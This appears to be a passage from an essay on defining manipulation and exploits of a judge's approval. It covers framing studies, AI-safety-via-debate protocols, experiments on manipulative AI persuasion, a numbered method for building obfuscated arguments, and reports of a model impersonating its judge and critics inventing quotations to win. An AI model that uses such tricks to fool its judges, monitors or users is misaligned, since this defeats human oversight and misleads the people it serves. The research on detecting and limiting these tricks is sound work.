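Tversky and Kahneman devised their wordings themselves, whereas Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, used a computer to search for ways to influence people. They first trained a neural network to predict people's choices in a simple game, using records of normal play. They then trained a second program, the adversary, to steer the network's choices. Because the adversary trained against the network, it could play far more games than any volunteer would tolerate. Finally, they tested the adversary on new human players.

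In one game, players repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiley face when they earned a reward. The adversary had to place exactly 25 rewards behind each square but could choose when to place them. It tried to make players prefer one of the squares, and 157 people chose that square 70% of the time. In simulations, the adversary first rewarded the target square until the player settled on it. It then placed the other square's rewards on turns when the player was unlikely to choose that square, so the player never saw most of them.

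In a second game, players had to press a key when they saw one shape and hold back when they saw another, rarer one. Changing only the order of the shapes raised the average number of mistakes from 9.5 to 11.7 over 350 turns.

In a third game, the human player could invest money with the adversary over ten rounds. The experimenters tripled each investment, and the adversary decided how much to pay back. One adversary, trained to earn as much as possible, paid back generously at first, then less, and nothing in the last round. Another, trained to equalize the two players' total earnings, also encouraged people to invest, and left a smaller gap in earnings than random repayments did. Both adversaries used the same kind of knowledge about how people respond to repayments, but many people would object only to the first.

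A later contest used the game with two squares. *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, which set out the task, calculates that there are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ ways to place the rewards in advance over 100 turns, and argues for searching them with an accurate mathematical model of the player. The winners, Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), instead relied on the simple idea that patterns attract people, as they describe in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*. Their program rewarded the target side in a regular pattern, which broke off whenever the player tried the other side. Players chose the target 69.8% of the time, so an attacker may not need a detailed model of the victim.

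The players had some reason for their bias. In their experience, the other side did reward them less often, because the program placed that side's rewards on turns when they were not choosing it. The bias still cost them money. Players who divided their choices fairly evenly earned 28 rewards on average, compared with 24.6 for the rest.

This is a clear case of instability in one sense, since the total rewards are equal and only their timing changes the preference. But players saw different evidence under different schedules, and it would be odd to ask them to ignore it, so in another sense the test doesn't apply.

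### Changes that should matter after all

This approach depends on a list of changes that "should not matter", and the list is easy to get wrong. The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie have argued that logically equivalent descriptions can convey different information, because speakers don't choose between them at random. For example, people are more likely to call a glass "half full" if it was empty before, so a listener can infer something about the glass's history from the phrase.

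Suppose surgeons who favour an operation say "90% survive" four times out of five and "10% die" otherwise, while surgeons who have doubts say "90% survive" only two times out of five. By Bayes' rule, hearing "90% survive" should double a patient's odds that the surgeon favours the operation (0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 2). A patient who agrees after hearing "90% survive" but refuses after hearing "10% die" may be responding sensibly to a hint about the surgeon's opinion.

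The disease problem might work in a similar way. David Mandel has suggested that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the certain option better in that version. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that people should then respond to the wording in the same way in the first and second problems they see, but their choices in the second moved closer to an even split. Experts presumably know that the numbers are exact, so they should also show a smaller effect, but they didn't. These results count against Mandel's reading as the whole explanation, though they don't rule out other hints in the wording. Kühberger describes an experiment in which the effect of wording disappeared when the certain option said both that 200 people would be saved and that 400 would die. It is unclear whether this happened because people saw both "saved" and "die" or because they saw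 both numbers.

One way to test whether people infer something from the choice of wording would be to tell participants that a coin toss had decided it. The choice would then carry no information, so any remaining difference in judgments between the wordings would need another explanation.

Kühberger reports that the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez goes further, arguing that it can be rational to value an act differently under two descriptions, even for someone who knows they describe the same act. In the Greek story, Agamemnon knows that killing his daughter Iphigenia is both obeying a goddess and murdering his child, but each description draws attention to a different reason. This seems right as an account of how torn Agamemnon feels, but it is less convincing for the disease problem, where a person who has read both versions has no new reason to consider.

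Order can matter legitimately too. A teacher who explains fractions before percentages is not manipulating the class, and students who get the lessons in reverse may understand less. Similarly, people who judge the push first may notice something the two cases have in common and so judge the switch better. To tell learning apart from other effects of order, we could let everyone see both cases and then revise both answers. If order only affects how quickly people notice the similarity, their final answers should agree. If the answers still differ, as they did for the two friends with their two books, order has affected their judgments in some way other than helping them learn.

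### Is an unstable approval an exploit?

The stability test gives an absurd result for the disease problem if it is used as a definition. Suppose a health official recommends the certain programme and says how many lives it will save. Many people approve who would have refused if the official had talked about deaths instead, so the recommendation counts as an exploit. Recommending the risky programme by talking about deaths also counts as an exploit, because many people approve who would have refused if the official had talked about lives saved. The test therefore treats an honest official who picks either wording without thinking about it the same as a dishonest one who tested both.

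The 50-point gap shows that the students' judgment was vulnerable to wording. Whoever words the question can influence the answer, even without meaning to. That is a good reason to trust the answer less and to show people both descriptions, but it doesn't mean that either description is a trick.

The definition can also misclassify an unwelcome truth, even one supported by good evidence. A judge may accept the claim when rested and reject it when tired, or accept it in a gentle letter and reject it in a blunt one with the same content. Because the judge's approval is unstable, the claim counts as an exploit under the definition.

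The test works better on the trigger phrase, at least if rewording is on the list, because the three words cause the approval and synonyms probably would not. For the selected brief, the test could measure how much the sender gained by choosing the words. If 80% of judges approve the brief but only 50% approve a faithful paraphrase by someone else, the wording accounts for 30 percentage points, though the original may just be clearer. The novel is harder to test because nobody can say what a faithful paraphrase of a novel would be. A plot summary would convert few readers, but it would also leave out most of what the novel's readers responded to.

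An attacker who knows the list can defeat the test altogether by keeping only those messages for which

J(t(x), c) = approve, for every t on the list.

The test would give a perfect score to a message that succeeds in any wording, in any order, and with both rested and tired judges, even though such a message is more dangerous than one that works only when judges are tired. The flawed plan could get the same score without any attacker, because a committee that doesn't understand the step containing the error may approve the plan however it is worded and whatever the time of day.

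## Flaws that a competent critic could expose

A committee that approves the flawed plan in every wording may still reject it once an engineer shows them the step that will fail. This suggests a definition based on what other people can find wrong with an input. Let K be a critic with a stated ability, let b be the time and resources the critic has, and let k be the objection that K produces within b. Then x is misleading relative to K and b if

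J(x, c) = approve, but J(x followed by k, c) ≠ approve.

The committee can apply this definition without an answer key by voting, listening to the engineer and voting again. But the formula doesn't require k to be a good objection, and adding that requirement would bring back the need for a standard.

Whether a plan counts as misleading depends on K and b. If an accountant finds nothing wrong with the plan in an hour, but a railway engineer finds the error in a day, the plan is misleading relative to the engineer with a day but not relative to the accountant with an hour. We have to fix K and b in advance, because otherwise anyone who dislikes a plan could keep hiring critics until one finds a flaw. An error counts the same whether or not the plan's author made it deliberately.

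### Letting both sides answer

The planner may have a good reply to the engineer, so a fair test should let the argument continue. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training AI systems through a zero-sum game of this kind. Two systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on lying being harder in this game than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues say only experiments can settle whether it is.

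In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. One system suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The first points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge never hears about beaches or the price of flights. But if both systems are good debaters, each will have used its best argument, so this exchange is evidence of how exchanges on other points would have gone. Similarly, a beginner can learn which of two Go players is stronger by watching a game and counting the score, without understanding the moves.

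A judge can settle hard questions this way. Suppose a debater states the number of primes below a million. The judge can't count them, but can ask for separate figures for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the total is wrong, at least one of these figures must be wrong, and the opponent says which. After about twenty halvings a single number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

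The flawed plan could fail in a similar debate. Suppose it schedules a train every ten minutes in each direction on a line with six kilometres of single track, and the committee approves it. The engineer objects that a train at 60 km/h takes six minutes to cross the single track, so one train each way takes twelve minutes, but the timetable allows only ten. The planner replies that trains could cross at 90 km/h, so the two would take only eight minutes. The engineer answers that an old bridge on that stretch has a 60 km/h limit, and the planner has no reply. The committee can now decide by looking up the bridge's speed limit.

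The plan would have passed if the debate had ended after the planner's reply. Irving and colleagues want debates to continue until neither side can change the judge's mind, and they suggest asking for the judge's opinion after each statement to see whether it settles. The planner could also offer to build a second track, but that would be a different plan, and a debater who switches arguments loses in their game.

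A critic may know exactly what is wrong with an answer and still have no permitted way to show it. In the first experiment in "AI safety via debate", the judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to commit to a false answer first, the honest player won 88.9% of the time. The successful lies were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Players could reveal only pixels with ink, so an honest player couldn't refute an "8" by showing a gap in the line.

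In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell treat debate as a practical way to approximate the judge's reflective equilibrium, which they take as the target when human answers are the only standard. They also warn that debate could amplify a judge's faults. For example, a prejudiced judge who enjoys hearing the prejudice confirmed will reward debaters for confirming it. They guess that debate helps judges above some threshold of ability and harms those below it.

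To find out which side of the threshold people are on, we need questions with known answers, since otherwise nobody can tell whether the right debater won. In one informal trial on theoretical computer science, a layperson who sat in on the debate misunderstood the question and believed the liar. The honest expert never noticed the misunderstanding. Irving and Askell fixed this in the next trial by letting a judge ask questions. A competent critic therefore has to know both the subject and what the judge is thinking.

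### Errors that neither side can find

The engineer won by locating the error. In 2020, after testing debates between people on physics questions, Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, reported that a dishonest debater can often construct an argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate. They called this an obfuscated argument, and described roughly how to make one:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend, which may be false.
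2. Find a supporting claim that is probably true if your answer is right, and has about an even chance of being true if your answer is wrong.
3. Make sure the claim would really help your case if people accepted it, and sounds like something an honest debater would say.
4. Argue for that claim in the same way, and repeat.

A debater with a false answer ends up with a large structure of plausible claims, some of them false, without knowing which.

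Barnes and Christiano give a simplified example with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors nobody has published. A quick test shows that the number is not prime. A dishonest debater argues that it is prime because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false, but to say reliably which one, they would in effect have to factor the number. Splitting the ranges further doesn't help, because almost every small range contains no factor.

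Now suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false. A critic with time to check ten of them at random has a 1% chance of finding it. The critic can honestly say that the conclusion is wrong and that any particular step is probably fine. But a dishonest critic can say the same about an argument whose 1,000 steps are all true. In both cases the judge sees one step after another pass inspection. (In the RSA example an honest debater might persuade the judge that factoring is unusually hard, so that failing to find an error means little. Barnes and Christiano thought the physics arguments were harder to tell apart.)

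A debater's argument can differ from the reasons that convinced them without being suspect, because honest experts often have to argue this way. They may know an answer through years of experience and then have to construct a long argument for a layperson who lacks it.

The definition fails to flag an obfuscated argument because no critic with a realistic budget can point out what is wrong. If critics could win by saying only that there must be an error somewhere, they could defeat any long argument. A computer could find the error if the argument were written as a formal proof in Lean, where it can check every step, but nobody can write the whole case for a railway that way.

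### Asking the critic for probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the critic an easier job. One AI, the prover, divides a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, doesn't have to find a false one and only gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks one of these claims and says whether its probability is too low or too high. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one that a person can judge directly. In the last round the prover's reward is

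s × (h − p),

where p is the estimator's probability, h is 1 if the person accepts the claim and 0 if not, and s is +1 if the prover said "too low" and −1 if the prover said "too high". The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

Suppose there are ten claims that a person can judge, one is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a probability of 0.9. If the prover picks one and says "too low", the prover gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time:

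0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

The prover can't profit without some idea of where the error is, so the estimator no longer has to find it.

A dishonest estimator can exploit the same rule. Suppose all ten claims are true, but the estimator says that exactly one is false and that it can't tell which. It again gives each claim a probability of 0.9, but it gives the whole argument, which needs all ten, a probability of zero. The estimator is completely wrong about the conclusion, yet an honest prover who contests any one claim gains only 0.1.

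To deal with this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the honest prover's argument to be stable. It is stable with constant ρ if, whenever each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong,

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε.

For the chain of ten claims, ρ is 10, since ten error probabilities of 0.1 can add up to certain failure. Their example of a more stable argument relies on a majority of drug studies. Suppose 200 of 300 studies find that a drug works. At least 50 of the 200 would have to be wrong to destroy the majority. On average, at most 200ε of them are wrong, so the chance of 50 or more being wrong is at most 200ε ÷ 50, or 4ε, and ρ is 4. With 3,000 studies in the same proportion, ρ would still be 4, whereas a chain becomes less stable with every added step.

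Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results for problems that divide up in this way. A prover who knows the answers and has a stable argument can win against any estimator. Against a prover who gives wrong answers, an estimator with somewhat more computing power can win on average, even if the argument is unstable. However, a prover whose argument is correct but unstable loses. Mathematical proofs are often unstable in this sense, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking mathematical claims in Lean and using debate for the rest. The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper contained an error, which the July 2026 version corrects by using the definition of stability above.

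The critic-relative definition accepts an argument unless someone exposes a flaw, whereas this protocol rejects one unless its defender can show that the doubts are exaggerated. Someone who reaches a startling moral conclusion through a dozen debatable steps would probably lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think people should be suspicious of such arguments anyway, but an argument can lose this way without being an exploit.

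### A safety argument that leaves out values

Even a perfect protocol ends with a person judging something. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, sets out what else would have to be true for debate to make an AI system safe. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. Here the system is an AI that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by producing false results.

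Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an imaginary process called M, because debate is meant for questions that have no answer key. M would construct every possible argument and counterargument and have simulated human judges decide every branch. It would take far too much computation to run. The safety case needs evidence that debate gives nearly the same answers as M, and that M's answers are mostly true.

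The second part requires human input with "bounded systematic error". Random mistakes should cancel out over many debates, but a bias that consistently pushes judges one way will not, and the AI may learn to exploit it. In mathematics, researchers can measure such errors against known answers. Where no such answers exist, Buhl and colleagues suggest checking whether judgments look reasonable and whether known biases affect them, but note that people may also have undiscovered biases. They expect this to be one of the hardest parts of the case to support, and do not think anyone could yet make a strong case along these lines.

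They also limit the system to conceptual and empirical questions about AI research and exclude questions that involve value judgments. This makes the task easier, because bias in judging whether an experiment worked can be defined as a tendency to depart from what happened. For a question of value, M is just another idealization procedure, and calling it an error when a judge's verdict differs from M's assumes that M is the right procedure. The same problem affects the formal model in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), which measures a debate's error by how far its outcome is from the true answer.

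### What critics miss and what they invent

Two experiments from 2026 show how well AI critics do when researchers can check them. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) gave a strong language model programming problems or visual logic puzzles. A critic using the same model then agreed or disagreed with its answer, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. For comparison, the weaker model also judged answers that the strong model defended without a critic.

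Of all answers, 7% to 20% were wrong ones that critics endorsed, and 0.8% to 10.7% were correct ones that critics objected to. The table shows the endorsements as a share of wrong answers and the objections as a share of correct answers. The last column shows the change in the judge's score compared with having no critic. The score runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers.

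| Critic and judge | Task | Wrong answers endorsed | Correct answers objected to | Change in judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 22% | 1% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 51% | 3% | +15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 27% | 5% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 53% | 4% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | 37% | 16% | −0.2 |

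The last two changes are not statistically significant, and the gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 when the judge was given simpler instructions. The Opus critic missed half of the wrong answers but still helped a lot. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps if it spots wrong answers better than the unaided judge does and the judge checks its claims, though they caution that five pairs is a small sample.

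The gpt-oss judge often didn't check the critic's objections. In one case the critic correctly objected that a program would fail when the input was zero. The judge wrongly replied that the program had a special rule for zero, and approved it with 99% confidence. Because the objection didn't change the judge's approval, the program was not misleading according to the formula. The definition therefore depends on the judge's ability to use an objection as well as the critic's ability to find one.

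A judge can also reject a bad answer for a bad reason. In one puzzle, an Opus critic complained that a grid contained a 7 where it had a 6, and repeated the complaint after being corrected. That answer was right, but the same complaint about a wrong answer might have led the judge to the correct verdict. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that most studies of such methods record only whether the judge's verdict was correct, not whether the judge found the real error. Their datasets include wrong solutions in which experts have marked the mistakes, so researchers can test both the verdict and the reason for it.

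In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker model's approval as the reward. With no critic, the trained model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge. By 30% of the way through training, it did this about 90% of the time. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell.

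The researchers then trained the same model to also act as a critic, and rewarded the critic whenever the judge rejected a solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic, and stayed near its peak for much longer. Training with an answer key instead of a judge reached 77.3%.

But these results required a limit on the length of the critic's objections. In early trials without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards long answers. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic began inventing quotations. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions had no lasting effect, because the reward for winning had a stronger effect than the instruction. Kenton and colleagues think that critics will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

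Both experiments used tasks with known answers, such as programs that researchers could run against hidden tests. The answers let researchers count missed flaws and invented objections, and let Kenton and colleagues see that the long objections were winning unfairly. The critic persuaded the judge almost every time, so without the answers they could not have distinguished it from a very good critic. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it harder to tell sound reasoning from persuasive reasoning on subjective questions.

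### Objections that need a critic of their own

An objection can therefore exploit the judge just as the original input can. Suppose a Parade reader accepts vos Savant's correct advice to switch doors, then reads Sachs's letter and changes their mind. By the formula, the column was misleading relative to a critic who is a professional mathematician. An unwelcome truth is even more vulnerable to this, because a critic only has to encourage the resistance the judge already feels.

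The natural fix is to count an objection only if it survives criticism. Vos Savant could reply to Sachs that the host's knowledge matters, and playing a few hundred games would support her. But her reply could also be an exploit, so it needs a critic too, and so on. Debate ends this regress at a statement simple enough for the judge to get right unaided, such as the speed limit of a bridge or whether one number is prime. The method's reliability is therefore limited by how accurately the judge decides those statements.

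Suppose a trigger phrase makes the judge approve whatever comes after it. A critic who uses the phrase first will get any objection accepted, but the proposer can then repeat it and win the approval back, so the outcome depends only on who speaks last. Irving and colleagues doubt that one short sentence could take over a person's mind, and they hope that keeping statements short would give an opponent time to point out the attempt. That seems reasonable for an attack that takes many steps, but it doesn't help against a three-word phrase.

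A judge who finds a debate confusing can also decline to take a firm side. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) asked judges for probabilities, so that they could express low confidence when a debate was uninformative. It argued that debate would still be useful if judges could at least avoid being "exploitably confidently wrong". This works for questions of fact, where we can check whether the claims that a judge rates at 80% turn out true about 80% of the time. We can't do this for a claim like "strangers matter as much as family", because we have no independent way to establish whether it is true.

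### Disagreement about what counts as a flaw

Suppose the planner fixes the timetable, but the new line requires the town to demolish twelve homes and will save 20,000 commuters five minutes a day. A critic says the plan is flawed because it takes some people's homes to save other people time. The planner replies that this trade is the purpose of the plan and that refusing it would be the mistake. They agree on every fact, and more debate may not bring them closer to agreement on the plan.

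If the committee withdraws its approval after hearing the critic, the plan is misleading relative to that critic. But if the committee had first approved a plan to save the homes, and a critic who cared more about commuters had then changed its mind, that plan would be misleading too. So choosing a "competent" critic here partly means choosing whose values the critic should have.

People who disagree about values may still recognise some of the same flaws. Irving and Askell describe an experiment in which researchers sent employers about 5,000 job applications, randomly assigning each a typically White or typically African American name. The name affected how often employers responded. We may not know which applicants an employer ought to hire, but most people agree that the answer shouldn't depend on the name. A critic who showed an employer this pattern would expose a flaw by a standard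 the employer probably accepts.

We could therefore allow only objections that, if true, even the input's defenders would have to count against it, such as a false figure, a contradiction or a word that changes its meaning halfway through. This rule would count the broken timetable as a flaw but not the demolished homes. It would also count the selected brief as flawed if a critic could show that it left out facts its sender would admit were important. The novel would probably pass, because an egoist defending it would not accept an altruist's complaint that it makes readers selfish as an objection.

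## Definitions by the technique of influence

An egoist and an altruist may never agree on whether the novel's conclusion is a flaw, but they might agree about how the novel works on its readers. If it won them over by a trick, both could object to the trick, whatever they think of egoism. Definitions based on technique rely on this kind of agreement. Let L be a list of illegitimate ways to influence people. Then x is an exploit if

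J(x, c) = approve, x uses a technique on L, and the technique helped to win the approval.

This definition can be applied without knowing whether the conclusion is true. The friend who invented a neighbour's death to get a boiler inspected told a lie, which makes the message adversarial even though the boiler really was leaking. The hard part is deciding which techniques belong on L. Philosophers have mostly tried to answer this by looking for something that all manipulation has in common.

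### Four accounts of manipulation

On one account, manipulation is influence that bypasses the target's ability to reason. This fits the trigger phrase, and it would fit subliminal advertising if messages too brief to notice really made people buy things. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the account is too narrow, because guilt trips and nagging don't prevent deliberation. A man whose mother complains about a lonely Christmas may think for days before deciding to visit. If we extend the account to any influence that doesn't work by giving reasons, it becomes too broad, because graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body and dressing up for a job interview would count as manipulation. We could allow that feelings sometimes count as reasons, but then we would need a separate way to tell which appeals to feeling are legitimate, and the account was meant to provide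 one.

Another account distinguishes manipulation by its secrecy. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence people's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. They count an influence as covert if the target isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. This fits the disease problem, where people don't realise how much the wording affects them. An official might defend choosing the most effective wording on the grounds that every description needs some wording. The encyclopedia entry answers a similar argument with the example of a crowded subway carriage. Passengers can't avoid bumping into one another, but that doesn't excuse a man who bumps a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

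But some manipulation is done openly. Klenk's *(Online) Manipulation* collects examples from other philosophers and adds new ones. A father who thinks New York is dangerous tells his daughter all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, until she feels so guilty that she cancels the trip. An office worker who wants a promotion drinks in front of a rival who is a recovering alcoholic and praises drunkenness. He makes no secret of what he is doing, and the rival relapses. A woman with no plans for children sees more and more advertisements for baby products as she approaches thirty. She works in online marketing and knows why she is seeing them, but she starts to have doubts about not having children.

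Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to be hidden, then a customer who sees through a car dealer's flattery was never a target of manipulation, so what the dealer did depends on how alert the customer was. This matters less for defining an exploit, because an exploit has to win approval and a failed sales pitch doesn't. The examples matter more, since each shows an influence working on someone who could see it. (Klenk's own account replaces secrecy with indifference to whether the method of influence reveals any reasons.)

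The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulators try to make people's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for those states. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice. Shakespeare's Iago, for example, gives Othello false beliefs and groundless suspicions. Nagging is a counterexample, because a parent who buys a phone after a teenager has demanded it for a month may have no false beliefs or inappropriate feelings. In 2025 Noggle extended the account to cover people who give in against their better judgment, which he counts as another kind of mistake. The encyclopedia entry leaves open whether this extension is convincing.

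For judgments of value, the bigger problem is whose ideals to use. Some defenders of this account use objective ideals, but then we need to know which values are faulty, and that is the ground truth we lack. Others use the manipulator's own ideals. Then an egoist who wrote the novel to rid readers of what he considers a mistaken concern for strangers would not be manipulating them, but an altruist who wrote the same words for money might be.

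The fourth account treats manipulation as pressure too weak to count as coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a doctor who makes it clear to a patient that refusing a drug will upset the doctor. The patient isn't convinced that the drug is the best course, but takes it to stay on good terms. The account covers the nagging teenager but not a conman who calmly misdirects his victim without pressure. Most philosophers who discuss pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation.

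Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure covers more cases but doesn't explain why the two belong together. Shlomo Cohen argues in a 2025 book that no strict definition is possible, because influences resemble the clear examples of manipulation to varying degrees, with no sharp boundary. If Cohen is right, a list of techniques may be the best anyone can do.

### From accounts to a list

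*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) lists techniques of influence for AI systems that write text. It defines an output as manipulative if it is likely to change what people believe, prefer or do by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to damage their decision-making. The definition doesn't require intent, so people can apply it without settling whether a program has intentions.

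From a review of research and workshops with academics, they compiled six groups of techniques and ranked them by risk of harm.

| Group | Examples | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Deception and lack of transparency | Claiming false expertise, posing as a human | Higher |
| Manipulative strategies | Gaslighting, fearmongering, threats, pressure to conform | Higher |
| Anthropomorphism (seeming human) | Saying "I", simulating emotions | Intermediate |
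| Trust and rapport | Politeness, flattery, claiming shared interests | Intermediate |
| Changing how a choice appears | Default options, framing, cherry-picking facts | Intermediate |
| Personalisation | Adapting to the user's views or personality | Lower |

The ranking concerns "process harm", which is damage to a person's ability to decide for themselves, whether or not the decision turns out badly. An honest argument can still have a harmful outcome. For example, someone may give good reasons for feeding a child a nutritious meal, not knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. The flawed plan is similar if its author overlooked the error.

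The table can't serve as L unchanged, because it includes politeness. El-Sayed and colleagues do not claim that everything in it is illegitimate, and they say the ranking is not an exact science. They concede that the distinction between rational persuasion and manipulation, which the International AI Safety Report 2026 calls contentious, is "hard to sustain in practice". Their example is a fitness coach who cites sound evidence for the benefits of exercise and also shames the client about their body. If the client then joins a gym, neither may know whether the shaming helped.

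### Testing the techniques on 10,101 people

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, several of whom had worked on the list, then measured how often an AI model used some of these techniques and how far it changed people's minds. They ran nine experiments with 10,101 participants in total, one on public policy, one on finance and one on health in each of the United Kingdom, the United States and India.

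Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100, for instance on how far they supported police use of live facial recognition, how they would divide money between a safe fund and a risky one, or which of two food supplements they preferred. About a third then read cards with one-sided information. The others chatted for at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers had given a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. The researchers also told the model to use manipulative techniques with about half of these participants, and not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone with the rest. Participants then gave their view again and could act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment. The funds, supplements and campaign groups were fictional, as the researchers explained afterwards.

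Akbulut and colleagues looked for eight techniques, which they call manipulative cues:

- appeals to fear;
- appeals to guilt;
- turning people against another group;
- making people doubt those around them, or institutions such as the media;
- making people doubt their own perception;
- false promises;
- pressure to conform; and
- false urgency or scarcity.

The researchers count the use of a cue as harmful in itself, whereas the EU's ban on manipulative AI requires significant harm or the likelihood of it. A second language model searched the public policy conversations for cues. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the researchers told Gemini to use them, and in 8.8% when they gave Gemini only the hidden goal.

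The next table shows how views changed. "Strengthened" is the share of people undecided or already leaning towards the promoted side who moved at least half the remaining distance towards it. "Changed sides" is the share of people leaning the other way who crossed the midpoint. The percentages are calculated from the counts that Akbulut and colleagues give.

| Subject and outcome | Model told to manipulate | Model given only the goal | Cards |
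|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Policy: changed sides | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Finance: strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Finance: changed sides | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Health: strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health: changed sides | 55% | 41% | 46% |

On public policy, both versions of the model changed more views than the cards did. The two versions did not differ significantly, although one used cues more than three times as often. The pattern was the same for signing a petition (40% and 39%, against 34% for the cards). Donations did not differ significantly between the three groups.

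In finance, the model's lead over the cards was much larger. The version told to manipulate strengthened more people's views than the other version did, but was not significantly better at making people switch sides. Both versions led more people to invest a bonus in their chosen strategy (62% and 60%, against 52%).

On health, the version told to manipulate made more people change sides than the version with only a goal or the cards did. The version with only a goal strengthened fewer people's preferences than the cards did, and neither version significantly affected what people did. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the health cards may have been unusually persuasive because they looked like focus group reviews. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other subjects.

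A chat may change more minds than a set of cards without being manipulative, because it lasts longer and people can ask it questions. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the chat may have helped people engage with the technical details of the investments. Comparing the two versions of the model is a better test of the cues, because both were chats. On policy, the extra cues seem to have made little difference. In finance and health, the instruction to manipulate sometimes made a difference, but the researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, so we can't tell whether the cues were responsible.

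### Which cues worked, and who can recognise them?

The formula requires that the technique helped to win the approval, and a count of cues can't show this. Akbulut and colleagues therefore checked whether people were more likely to change their views or act in conversations that contained a particular cue. Where the model had appealed to fear or guilt, people were less likely to move its way. Where it had turned them against another group, or made them doubt the people and institutions around them, their beliefs were more likely to change. (These are the corrected results. The original version of the paper contained an error in how the team had filtered the data.)

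The correlations are hard to interpret. If the model used fear when participants were already resisting, fear would appear ineffective even if it had worked on some of them. The researchers also ran many comparisons without adjusting for the chance that a few would look significant by luck.

It is also unclear how well anyone can recognise a cue. The language model that searched for cues matched experts' labels about 95% of the time on clear examples, but matched lay raters' labels only 57% of the time on harder ones. The researchers also asked experts to label a small sample of the harder examples. Although the experts and lay raters had read the same definitions, they disagreed about which replies were manipulative, with an agreement score of −0.046 on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The experts' agreement score with the language model was 0.15.

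The definitions may be partly responsible. An appeal to fear counts as a cue if it exaggerates or invents a danger, a promise counts if the reward is very unlikely to arrive, and blaming a group counts if the blame is unfair. To apply these definitions, a rater has to know how great the danger is, how likely the reward is, and how much blame the group deserves. These entries therefore need a ground truth, although a list of techniques was attractive because it seemed to work without one. For facial recognition, a rater can look up how often the police have arrested the wrong person, but how much anyone should fear the loss of privacy is partly a question of value, which arrest records can't settle.

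### Persuasion by quantity

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (June 2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found a source of persuasive power that none of the eight cues covers. They reported four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a policy for the UK from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI trying to persuade them, and rated it again. The researchers measured how much further these people's ratings moved than those of people who had chatted with an AI about something non-political.

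Ordinary people recruited online moved their partners by 4.7 points, and professional canvassers moved theirs by 6.9. Debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and who had paid preparation and cash prizes for doing well, moved theirs by 8.3. The AI systems moved theirs by about 12.9. The debaters then practised against the AI and could see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations, but their result rose only to 9.7, which was not a significant improvement.

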